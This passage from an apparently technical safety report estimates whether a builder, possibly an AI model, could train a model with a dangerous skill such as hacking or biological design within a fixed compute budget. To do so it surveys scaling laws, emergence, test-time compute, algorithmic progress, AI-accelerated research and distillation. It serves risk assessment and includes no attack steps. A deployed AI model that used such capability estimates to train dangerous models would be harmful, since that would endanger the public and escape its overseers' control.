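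Some of this irregularity comes from testing models that are too weak for the task. Krajewski and colleagues got reliable fits only above a compute threshold that varied by task, and they excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. Better methods may also help. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict the rest of a training run from its first fifth. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves, even though they gave the curves the true loss. A developer can't use this method before training starts. More worryingly, the curves' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on repeat runs of familiar ones, and a model built with a new recipe would be unfamiliar.

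The developer has one advantage over these researchers, who mostly want to predict the performance of models larger than any they have trained. All three reference budgets fall within the range already used to train existing models, so the developer doesn't have to extrapolate far in compute. The main uncertainty is how much better a different training recipe could do.

### Learning from published models

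One way to study different recipes is to compare models that other people have trained. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected 77 models from 21 families, a family being a set of models of different sizes from one developer. They found that three numbers per model explained about 97% of the variation in scores on eight benchmarks. The first, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80%. Within a family, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of ability, but families differ in how much:

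> ability ≈ θ × log(compute) + ν, with separate values of θ and ν for each family

The team fitted curves from ability to task scores on 47 weaker models and used them to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. The method also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on tests of AI agents, using only much weaker models. Raw training compute was a much worse predictor, because the same number of FLOP produces more ability in some model families than in others. A developer setting a bound should therefore use the best family at each budget, not the average.

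Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, come closer to this. Using about 7,000 models, mostly post-trained ones, they estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pretraining compute. That is the score that only 2% of models with that much compute would beat. For 1e24 FLOP, the large budget, they got:

| Benchmark | What it tests | 98th-percentile score |
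|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such lines last by fitting them to older models and checking them against newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models above the line stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%. Mathematics was the main exception. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the 98th-percentile score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Better training can probably improve reasoning more than knowledge, because facts take up space in a model's parameters, while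 a method for solving problems may need very little. The 54% in the table is probably too low for a builder working today, because it comes from a fit that pools old and new models.

These lines come closest to the upper bound that the safety claim needs, but they aren't true upper bounds. By design, about one model in 50 lies above each line, and an ideal builder's model would be among them. The people who built these models also wanted useful assistants, and few were trying to get the highest possible score on one skill.

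### Putting benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark only distinguishes between models for which it is neither too easy nor too hard. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models on a single scale to get round this. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the predicted score is:

> score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

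A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with difficulty 2.0 and slope 3, GPT-4 would score about 23% and GPT-5 about 88%. Epoch AI applies the same method to current data in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers also use such scales to estimate how fast training becomes more efficient.

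The scale agrees fairly well with a different kind of measure, METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. Capability on the scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 62% for the median single benchmark. In principle, a developer could predict the capability that a compute budget would produce, place a test of the dangerous skill on the same scale, and measure the gap between them.

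But one number can't describe every model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Few models do well on new and very hard benchmarks, so almost all the data comes from the flat part of the curve, and the fit probably makes the benchmark look harder than it is. Tests of dangerous skills are often new and hard, so the danger could look further away than it is.

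### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to "emergent" abilities, which seemed absent from small models and seemed to appear abruptly in larger ones. If dangerous skills emerge this way, we can't predict them by testing weaker models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts their argument that all-or-nothing scores create apparent jumps where continuous scores would show steady improvement. For example, if a model gets credit for a ten-digit answer only when every digit is right, improving its accuracy on each digit from 80% to 90% raises its score from about 11% to 35%, and improving it to 99% raises the score to 90%.

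The format of a question can also make steady progress look like a jump. Bhagia and colleagues could measure steady progress in small models by checking which full answer a model assigned the highest probability. When they listed the options and asked for a letter, models seemed to have no ability until they had several billion parameters. Testing too few models also makes a steep curve look like a jump. Ruan and colleagues examined four tasks that Wei's group had labelled emergent and found smooth S-shaped curves. They could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to predict where scores would start to rise sharply.

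Some jumps remain even when the metric changes, however. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues rescored two exam benchmarks with continuous measures, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks where changing the metric doesn't remove the jump, including modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet.

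*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that small models trained to add numbers, differing only in their random seed, split into a group that did well on longer numbers and a group that did badly. The split also appeared with a continuous measure of performance. A curve through the average would hide it, which matters because a builder that has enough compute for ten runs will keep the best one.

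Smoother metrics narrow the dispute and make prediction easier, but a dangerous capability can still emerge quickly. An attack that needs 20 steps in a row succeeds 12% of the time if each step works 90% of the time, and 36% of the time if each step works 95% of the time. It's safer to predict the success rate per step, which changes gradually, and then use it to calculate the chance of completing the whole task.

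### Extra computation at the time of use

A trained model can do better if it gets more computation when someone uses it, for example to reason for longer or to try many times. Training FLOP don't include any of this. For repeated attempts, *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual formula:

> −log pass@k ≈ u × k^(−v)

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds 20% of the time on one attempt, and the negative logarithm of pass@k is proportional to k^-0.3, then at least one of 100 attempts succeeds about 67% of the time. In 2025 Krajewski and colleagues measured pass@k on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and found that extra attempts helped more when the model had more training compute.

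Attempting a task takes far less compute than training. The 6-billion-parameter model from the middle budget needs about 1.2e14 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens. A thousand attempts of that length would use less than 0.003% of the budget. The developer should therefore assume that the built model gets as many attempts as the task allows.

More attempts help only if someone or something can pick out the good one. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five inexpensive models up to four times the usual token allowance on 350 tasks. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rose from 77% to 87% in competition mathematics by writing three answers and choosing one. In programming, the models could run two programs on example inputs and keep the better one, which improved four of the five and left Flash at 99%. When the models had to judge three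 programs themselves, their average score fell by 8.6 points because they often failed to return a usable choice. Keeping the first program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points.

Extra computation did little to help on tasks that involved taking actions in apps. Flash's score rose from 49% to 51% when it compared plans first, and fell to 34% when it kept reviewing its own work. All five models already reason at length before giving a single answer, so these results don't include the gains from that reasoning.

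That earlier gain was probably large. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared models trained to reason before answering with earlier ones. On three of four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, reasoning models brought a one-off jump, and progress was then two to three times as fast. The faster progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Reasoning models used both more reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of use, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A developer who had estimated the link between pretraining compute and capability from 2023 models would have set the bound too low.

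### Narrow models

A builder that wants one skill doesn't need a good general model. Chess programs, the extreme case, can beat every human player on an ordinary laptop but can't do anything else. A language model's skills depend heavily on its training text. The Apple team trained its main models on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. Other models that it trained only on web pages still improved on general questions but scored at chance on programming and mathematics. Code made up 15% of the mixture, so a builder that used only code could train on nearly seven times as much of it for the same compute. The real benefit would be smaller, because other text also helps with programming.

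Yang and colleagues' results include a harmless example of how uneven a model's abilities can be. They gave 100 programming-contest problems to Flash and to Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model that charges about 17 times as much per token of output. Flash solved 99 and Opus 93, at average costs of 1.3 and 2.8 cents per problem. In the other three domains Opus was far ahead:

| Domain | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
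|---|---|---|
| Contest programming | 99% | 93% |
| Competition mathematics | 77% | 95% |
| Tasks in apps | 49% | 93% |
| Command-line tasks | 10% | 43% |

Anyone who judged Flash by the last three rows would have badly underestimated its programming ability. Flash is a general model, and a model built for a single skill could be even more uneven. Price, however, is only a loose guide to a model's size or training compute.

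Biological design models, which work with biological sequences more than with ordinary text, are another reason not to rely on a general curve. Hooker (2024) notes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that notable biology and vision models typically need far less training compute than language models. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 1e23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general threshold. The large budget is ten times the biological threshold. A model trained with that budget would not necessarily be dangerous, and Hooker notes that some models had already passed the threshold without clearly posing more risk, but scores on general language benchmarks can't show whether it would be.

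### Compute as a rough filter

Hooker argues more broadly that training compute is a poor proxy for risk. Regulators chose thresholds of 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP without justifying them. Meanwhile, the best average score on a public leaderboard among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. Training FLOP also don't measure the gains from extra computation at the time of use, or from several weak models that can be combined into a stronger system.

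Some of this evidence is about model size more than compute. Llama 3 8B has about 1/22 as many parameters as Falcon 180B, but it used roughly a fifth of the compute because it trained on about 15 trillion tokens rather than 3.5 trillion. A fivefold difference in compute still matters for a bound.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a rough proxy can still be a useful first filter. Compute is easy to count, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. A regulator can use it to decide which models need closer testing, then rely on the results of those tests. Hooker partly agrees and would keep compute as one measure in an index that also includes tests of the specific risks, with a threshold that moves as models change.

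The reply is reasonable for regulation, where a filter can be useful even if it misses a few dangerous small models. A safety bound, however, is false if even one such model can be trained within the budget. Compute works best as a filter when the margin is huge. For example, a general model trained from scratch on the small budget would be so weak that even a large error in its predicted score would hardly matter. At the large budget, or for a narrow model at any budget, the developer needs measurements of the skill itself.

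### What a usable threshold looks like

A developer needs to define T, the level at which danger begins, using a score that rises gradually, such as the share of stages a model completes in a practice attack or the probability it gives to the correct next step. A pass-or-fail definition such as "the model can carry out a serious cyberattack" leaves no curve to fit, because every weaker model fails.

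Weaker models also have to score above chance, so the test needs easy items as well as hard ones. The developer can run it on existing models trained with between 1e19 and 1e24 FLOP and draw a line through the best results at each compute level. These models should get the same post-training, tools and number of attempts that a capable builder would give its own model, because otherwise the line will be too low.

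A bound on a dangerous capability should be based on tests and models specific to that domain. A bound on hacking should use models trained intensively for programming and security, and a bound on biological design needs its own tests and its own curve. A general capability index can help check the result, but it shouldn't replace these measurements.

It also makes sense to set T well below the point where harm becomes likely, because scores can rise steeply once they pass T. Suppose a score of 50% on the test would be dangerous and the test's slope is 3 on Ho and colleagues' scale. Setting T at 10% then leaves a margin of about 0.73 units of capability, roughly 70% of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

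## Correcting for better algorithms

Hoffmann's scaling law describes models that DeepMind had trained by early 2022. Researchers have since found better model designs, better ways to adjust the parameters and better text to train on, so a builder today can reach the same loss with less compute. A developer who doesn't correct the scaling law for this will underestimate what the builder could train. Researchers' estimates of how much more efficient training becomes each year range from about 1.6 times to 60 times, so their corrections for two years of progress could differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

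### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

The usual measure of a better recipe is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat this factor as a function of compute. If A is an older recipe and A′ a newer one, the gain f(C) is the number for which:

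> A′ with C/f(C) FLOP performs as well as A with C FLOP.

For example, if f(C) is 10 when C is 1e20 FLOP, the new recipe needs 1e19 FLOP to match a run that used 1e20 FLOP with the old one. The match can be in loss or in a benchmark score, and the gain may differ between them.

Effective compute is the amount of compute the old recipe would need to match the builder's best model. For a budget B, it is the value C_eff that satisfies:

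> C_eff = B × f(C_eff)

If the gain is the same at every scale, the developer multiplies the compute budget by it. A gain of 10 makes the small budget worth 1.4e20 FLOP, which lowers the scaling law's predicted loss from 2.86 to 2.51. If the gain grows with scale, the developer has to know how large it is at the scale in question, because a gain measured on multi-million-dollar training runs may be much too large for a $30 run.

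The gain also depends on which old recipe serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the one before. Compared with LSTMs, the main type of language model before 2017, the series seems to become 63% more efficient every year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, it stays twice as efficient throughout. Both comparisons are correct, but for a safety bound, the right reference is the recipe behind the scaling law the developer is using.

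### Estimates of the yearly rate

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. That is a factor of about 2.8 a year, which people usually round to 3, and about 22,000 over the whole period.

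*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price customers pay for a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Competition between companies and cheaper chips caused some of that fall. To remove those effects, the team looked only at open models and divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year. This measures efficiency in running models, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

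The *Rosetta Stone* paper by Ho, Denain and colleagues placed models on a common capability scale and estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability fell. Its main method gave a decrease by a factor of 6 a year, and two alternative methods gave factors of 10 and 20 a year.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The paper chooses a score on a capability index, finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them to estimate how quickly the required compute fell. Repeating this for a range of scores gives a median reduction of 16× a year, or a halving time of 2.9 months. A weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgement, gives about 60× a year, or a halving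 time of 2 months.

At the other extreme, Patel and Han (2026) measured progress directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models with each year's public recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 1e19 FLOP per run, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.57 a year from the oldest combination of recipe and text to the newest.

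| Estimate | Gain per year | What stays fixed | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | Score on easy benchmarks, at about 1e19 FLOP | 2019–2025 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3× (1.5× to 64×) | Pretraining loss | 2012–2023 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | Benchmark score, measured by the cost of using a model | Recent open models |
| *Rosetta Stone* | 6× (2× to 50×) | Position on a combined capability scale | Recent models |
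| MIRI | 16× median, 60× weighted average | Score on a capability index | 2023–2025 |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap comes from measuring different kinds of progress. MIRI's figures measure catching up, meaning how quickly other developers can reach a known level of capability with less compute. AI forecasters often care more about the frontier, meaning how much further the leading labs can get with the same compute. Catching up can be much faster, because a follower knows the goal is possible, can often read how someone else reached it, and can distil the leader's models. Catch-up rates usually include the gains from distillation without showing how large they are.

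Progress in catching up is usually the relevant kind for a safety bound, because if existing models have already reached the danger threshold T, the builder only has to reproduce what they can do. But correcting the from-scratch estimate with a catch-up rate and then correcting separately for distillation counts some of the same gain twice.

The estimates also depend on how progress is measured. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked only at pretraining loss, so their estimate leaves out the benefits of post-training. MIRI's and the *Rosetta Stone* estimates include some of those benefits because they use benchmark scores. But benchmark scores can exaggerate progress, since developers may train models to do well on those particular tests.

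Better data accounts for some of what people call algorithmic progress, and Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that this makes the label misleading. Companies have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and often synthetic text that targets the skills they want. Millidge's argument is supported by Patel and Han's experiment, in which better data was worth a factor of 12 at 1e19 FLOP between 2019 and 2025, while better model recipes were worth 3.7. A builder can use public data sets as easily as published algorithms, so a bound has to count both.

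Finally, the data are very noisy. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, whose author worked on two of these estimates, points out that one of MIRI's lines implies an improvement of 30,000× a year. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extending that rate to a full year would give a factor of 5 to the power 12, or about 244 million, so most of the difference between the two companies must have existed before that month. Statistical models that assume every lab has equally good methods at any given time have the same weakness. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rates as much as nine times too high.

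The essay's best guess is an efficiency gain of 10× a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. It also explains why it is hard to believe that better algorithms account for such a rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year would make the newer recipe about a million times more efficient, although the two designs are fairly similar. A more direct comparison suggests a smaller gain of 2× to 5× a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scored much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

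### Where the historical gains came from

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the factor of 22,000 by measuring the individual improvements behind it. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component at a time. In a small Transformer, they varied the activation function, the way the model represents word order, the normalisation, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters). They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

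The improvements also helped less in combination than their separate gains would suggest. A modern Transformer with all of them was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Two improvements may partly solve the same problem, so the second adds less. Patel and Han's figures show a similar gap. Their factors of 12 for data and 3.7 for recipes multiply to about 44, but 1.57× a year over six years is only about 15. A developer who multiplies gains from separate papers could therefore overestimate the total by a factor of almost 3.

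Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other papers for improvements they hadn't tested: about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The total was still 76×, nearly 300 times too small to explain the historical estimate.

They found most of the missing gain in improvements that become more valuable with scale. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes. The reducible part of the loss fell with compute to the power 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Replacing the Transformer's newer components with older ones hardly changed the exponent, so those components give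 about the same gain at any scale.

The other scale-dependent improvement was Hoffmann's correction to Kaplan's rule for splitting a compute budget between parameters and data. The two rules give similar results for small models, but Kaplan's wastes more and more compute as models grow.

At 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the reconstruction gives:

> 352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (better split) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

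Because these gains multiply, the paper compares their logarithms. On that measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of about 6.5, which might come from better data or from many small improvements that nobody tested.

The reconstruction extrapolates from experiments that used at most around 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP, so its figures at 1.3e22 FLOP assume that the same trends continue for another four or five factors of ten. When the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as much as they have tuned Transformers. The Epoch AI essay describes the argument as plausible but cautions against relying on one paper. The main qualitative result, the Transformer's growing advantage, is easier to believe than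 the total because it is visible within the range the team tested.

### What a small budget gains

If most of the progress came from scale-dependent changes, builders with little compute gained much less than the headline rates suggest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 1e16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have been worth only about 20×, less than the 32× from better hardware. The small budget is about a thousand times larger than 1e16 FLOP, but about a thousand times smaller than the 2023 budget for which they estimated a gain of 3,360×.

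Applying the historical rate to Hoffmann's curve would also count some gains twice. Hoffmann's models were already Transformers and used the better split between parameters and data, so the curve already includes both of the big scale-dependent gains. The main other improvements in the reconstruction are mixture-of-experts models, tokenizers and data, and together they give an estimated gain of only about 10 times. That figure leaves out anything discovered after 2023, however, and data sets have continued to improve.

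Patel and Han's experiment is the most direct test because its scale, 1e19 FLOP, is close to the small budget. They found that six years of improvements in recipes and data since 2019 were worth about 15 times as much compute. They say the true gain could be larger, because they tested only one recipe and one data set per year, which may not have been the best available. They also left out synthetic data, better tokenizers and text that human experts write for training. A different selection of text might have helped much more on tests of programming or problem-solving, which matters for a builder that wants a single skill.

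The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how much faster training can get when people concentrate on small models. Contestants train a language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The starting point, a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters), took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens. This is about 7.4e18 FLOP, or half the small budget. By early 2025, less than a year later, contestants had cut the record to about 3 minutes and 0.73 billion tokens, and it has fallen further since. At $3 per H100-hour, the cost dropped from $18 to about $1.20.

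A factor of about 15 in less than a year looks similar to MIRI's median rate, and it came from training on ordinary web text at a scale where progress is supposed to be slow. But the contestants started from a straightforward reproduction of an old model, so they could add years of known improvements at once. Some of the time saved also came from code that used the chips better, which doesn't reduce the number of operations a run needs. The contestants were also all aiming for the same loss on the same data set, so some of their tricks may not help with anything else.

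*Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, a summary of METR's analysis of the contest, adds that the record contains only the ideas that worked, and that tricks for a model of this size may not work for one with more than 100 billion parameters. The second problem hardly matters for the small budget, since the builder would be training a model about the size of the contestants'. It matters more for larger budgets, though some ideas do transfer. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained a trillion-parameter model using a version of Muon, an optimiser that became known through the contest.

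The contest weakens the reassuring conclusion somewhat. Large companies have little reason to look for methods that help only tiny models, so slow progress at small scale may partly reflect a lack of effort. A builder with $30 has a strong reason to look for such methods. For example, Patel and Han suggest that careful data filtering may help small models more than large ones, because a small model has no spare capacity for useless text.

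### Working out the correction

Suppose a developer has measured a scaling law with the best recipes available today and wants the bound to hold for two years. The small budget starts at 1.4e19 FLOP. Each yearly rate has to be squared to cover the two years. The last column gives the loss that today's recipe would reach with the resulting effective compute, using the refitted law in place of the developer's own.

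| Yearly gain | Gain over two years | Effective compute | Equivalent spending today | Equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.4e19 FLOP | $30 | 2.86 |
| 1.57× | 2.5 | 3.5e19 FLOP | $74 | 2.71 |
| 3× | 9 | 1.3e20 FLOP | $270 | 2.52 |
| 16× | 256 | 3.6e21 FLOP | $7,700 | 2.21 |
| 60× | 3,600 | 5.0e22 FLOP | $108,000 | 2.06 |

At 3× a year, the small budget is still far below the middle one. At 16× it almost catches up, and at 60× it is worth more than ten times today's middle budget. A developer should check the last row first. If even 5e22 FLOP isn't enough to reach T, the developer doesn't need to decide which rate is right.

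If the claim fails only at the higher rates, the developer has to judge whether those rates apply. They probably don't apply to a small model trained from random parameters without help from stronger models. A developer who used the original 2022 law would have to correct for nearly five years of progress. At 16× a year, the correction would be more than 400,000×, which would mean that $30 now buys a better model than Chinchilla, even though Chinchilla took about 40,000 times as much compute. At a budget close to $30, Patel and Han's 2025 recipe was only 15 times as compute-efficient as the 2019 baseline.

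A gain of 9 over two years therefore seems a reasonable central estimate for the small budget. It is well above the trend Patel and Han measured and somewhat below the speedrun's improvement. A more cautious developer could use 30, to allow for a builder that tunes everything to one skill. The middle and large budgets need larger allowances because they are closer to the scales at which researchers measured the faster rates, and because scale-dependent improvements would help more at those budgets.

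The factors of 256 and 3,600 are more relevant when the builder can query a strong teacher or download its weights. In that case, it's better to estimate the benefit of the teacher directly than to include it in a yearly rate.

### When AI finds the improvements

All these rates describe progress that people made, mostly without much help from AI. If AI models now do a large share of the research, these rates could underestimate current progress.

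The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate of the speedup, from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

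These figures measure the speed-up from every cause. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to more of it over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected less, predicting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

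Doubling the pace of progress greatly affects a bound because it squares the yearly gain. A rate of 3× a year becomes 9×, and the small budget's two-year factor rises from 9 to 81. If the original rate is 16× a year, the two-year factor rises from 256 to about 65,000, and $30 would then be worth nearly as much as the large budget is today. METR measured the capabilities of finished models, which also depend on post-training and total compute, so its estimate doesn't translate directly into training efficiency. Still, a developer who wants a bound to last two years should test it against at least a doubled rate.

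A builder with a fixed budget may not be able to repeat what a large company does, though. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the speed-up is below 50%, because faster researchers also give a company a reason to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to:

> (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

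In this model, ten times as much labour with the same compute makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast. A very capable builder model can supply plenty of labour, but its compute budget limits how many ideas it can test.

How much this limits the builder depends on the size of the experiments. If each run took 3 minutes, the speedrun's record in early 2025, the small budget would cover 25 runs with nothing left for the final model, and the middle budget would cover more than 8,000. A builder with the middle budget could therefore run hundreds of small experiments using only a tenth of its compute. But as Gundlach and colleagues describe, the methods that are most valuable at large scale may look unremarkable in small tests.

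AI has already contributed to some small-scale records. METR (2026) noted in July that people had used language models to produce speedrun entries. It added that these contributions were hard to compare with human effort and that reports tended to cover only the successes. A builder might also have learned unpublished methods if its developer trained it on internal code or documents. The starting materials S would then include methods that no public estimate covers.

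Anthropic may not be the only company whose AI is speeding up its research. In a November interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. The interview appeared in Arabic as Morris's *DeepMind: Our AI Models Develop Themselves* (2026).

### Who benefits from greater efficiency

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more people afford to train a model of a given capability, including a dangerous one. The performance effect lets everyone train a better model with the money they already have. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and smaller spenders follow as costs fall.

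The yearly rates give a rough idea of how long that takes. The large budget is about 70,000 times the small one. If training a model with some capability costs $2 million today, efficiency gains alone would bring the cost down to $30 in about 10 years at 3× a year, 4 years at 16×, or less than 3 years at 60×. A builder with the middle budget would wait about 5 years, 2 years or 16 months, respectively. If the budget is in dollars, cheaper chips would shorten all these waits.

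This order of events gives developers some warning. A dangerous capability will usually appear in an expensive model that its developer can test before anyone can train a model with that capability from scratch for a few thousand dollars. The warning is less useful if the expensive model's weights or outputs become available, because a small builder can then use them instead of waiting for training from scratch to become cheap.

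## Correcting for distillation from a stronger model

Even after corrections for better algorithms, the from-scratch estimate assumes that the builder trains its model on ordinary text. A builder with access to a stronger model can instead use distillation, with the stronger model as the teacher and its own model as the student.

Researchers have fitted a scaling law for one kind of distillation, in which the student copies the teacher's probabilities, and it predicts modest gains. Training an already capable student on a teacher's written answers has produced far larger gains for very little money, but nobody has a comparable law for this kind of training.

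### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary training, each position in a text has one right answer. If the text reads "the cat sat on the mat", the model's loss at the last word depends only on the probability it gave to "mat". A teacher can supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary, perhaps 40% for "mat", 20% for "sofa" and 5% for "roof", and the student learns to match the whole list. If p is the teacher's probability and q the student's, the losses at one position are:

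> ordinary training: −log q(next token in the text)
>
> distillation: −Σ p(a) × log q(a), summed over every token a in the vocabulary

The student learns from one sentence that "sofa" would also have fitted. Learning this from plain text would take many similar sentences.

Often the builder has only the teacher's written answers to work with. Companies rarely release their models' full probabilities, and models from different developers split text into different tokens, so their probabilities don't line up. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The teacher writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a set with known answers. The builder discards the examples with wrong answers and fine-tunes the student to predict the text of the remaining ones, token by token.

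The compute counted for a student model includes its own training and perhaps running the teacher, but not training the teacher. A published training cost can therefore be misleading. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.6 million. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, objects that this figure leaves out the data DeepSeek obtained by distilling American models.

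### The distillation scaling law

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities. In one set of runs, six teachers of different strengths each taught students of many sizes, at four levels of student compute. In another, the students stayed the same while the teachers varied in size and length of training. They also trained models without a teacher for comparison.

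They fitted this law to 697 distillation runs, with errors of about 1% or less:

> L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′

L_S is the student's loss on real text, L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's parameter count, and D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on D_S tokens. The other symbols are fitted constants.

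The first term, L_T, is the loss of a perfect copy of the teacher. The rest of the formula is the loss the student adds by copying imperfectly. The final bracket resembles Hoffmann's law and shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. The factor L_T^(−c₀), with c₀ about 2.5, grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to copy. Lowering the teacher's loss from 2.4 to 1.8 doubles this factor.

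The square bracket compares the teacher with the student. If the teacher is much stronger, the bracket is close to 1 and has little effect. If the student could nearly reach the teacher's level by ordinary training, the bracket shrinks quickly, and the student copies the teacher almost perfectly. The constant d₁, about 1.3, sets where this transition happens.

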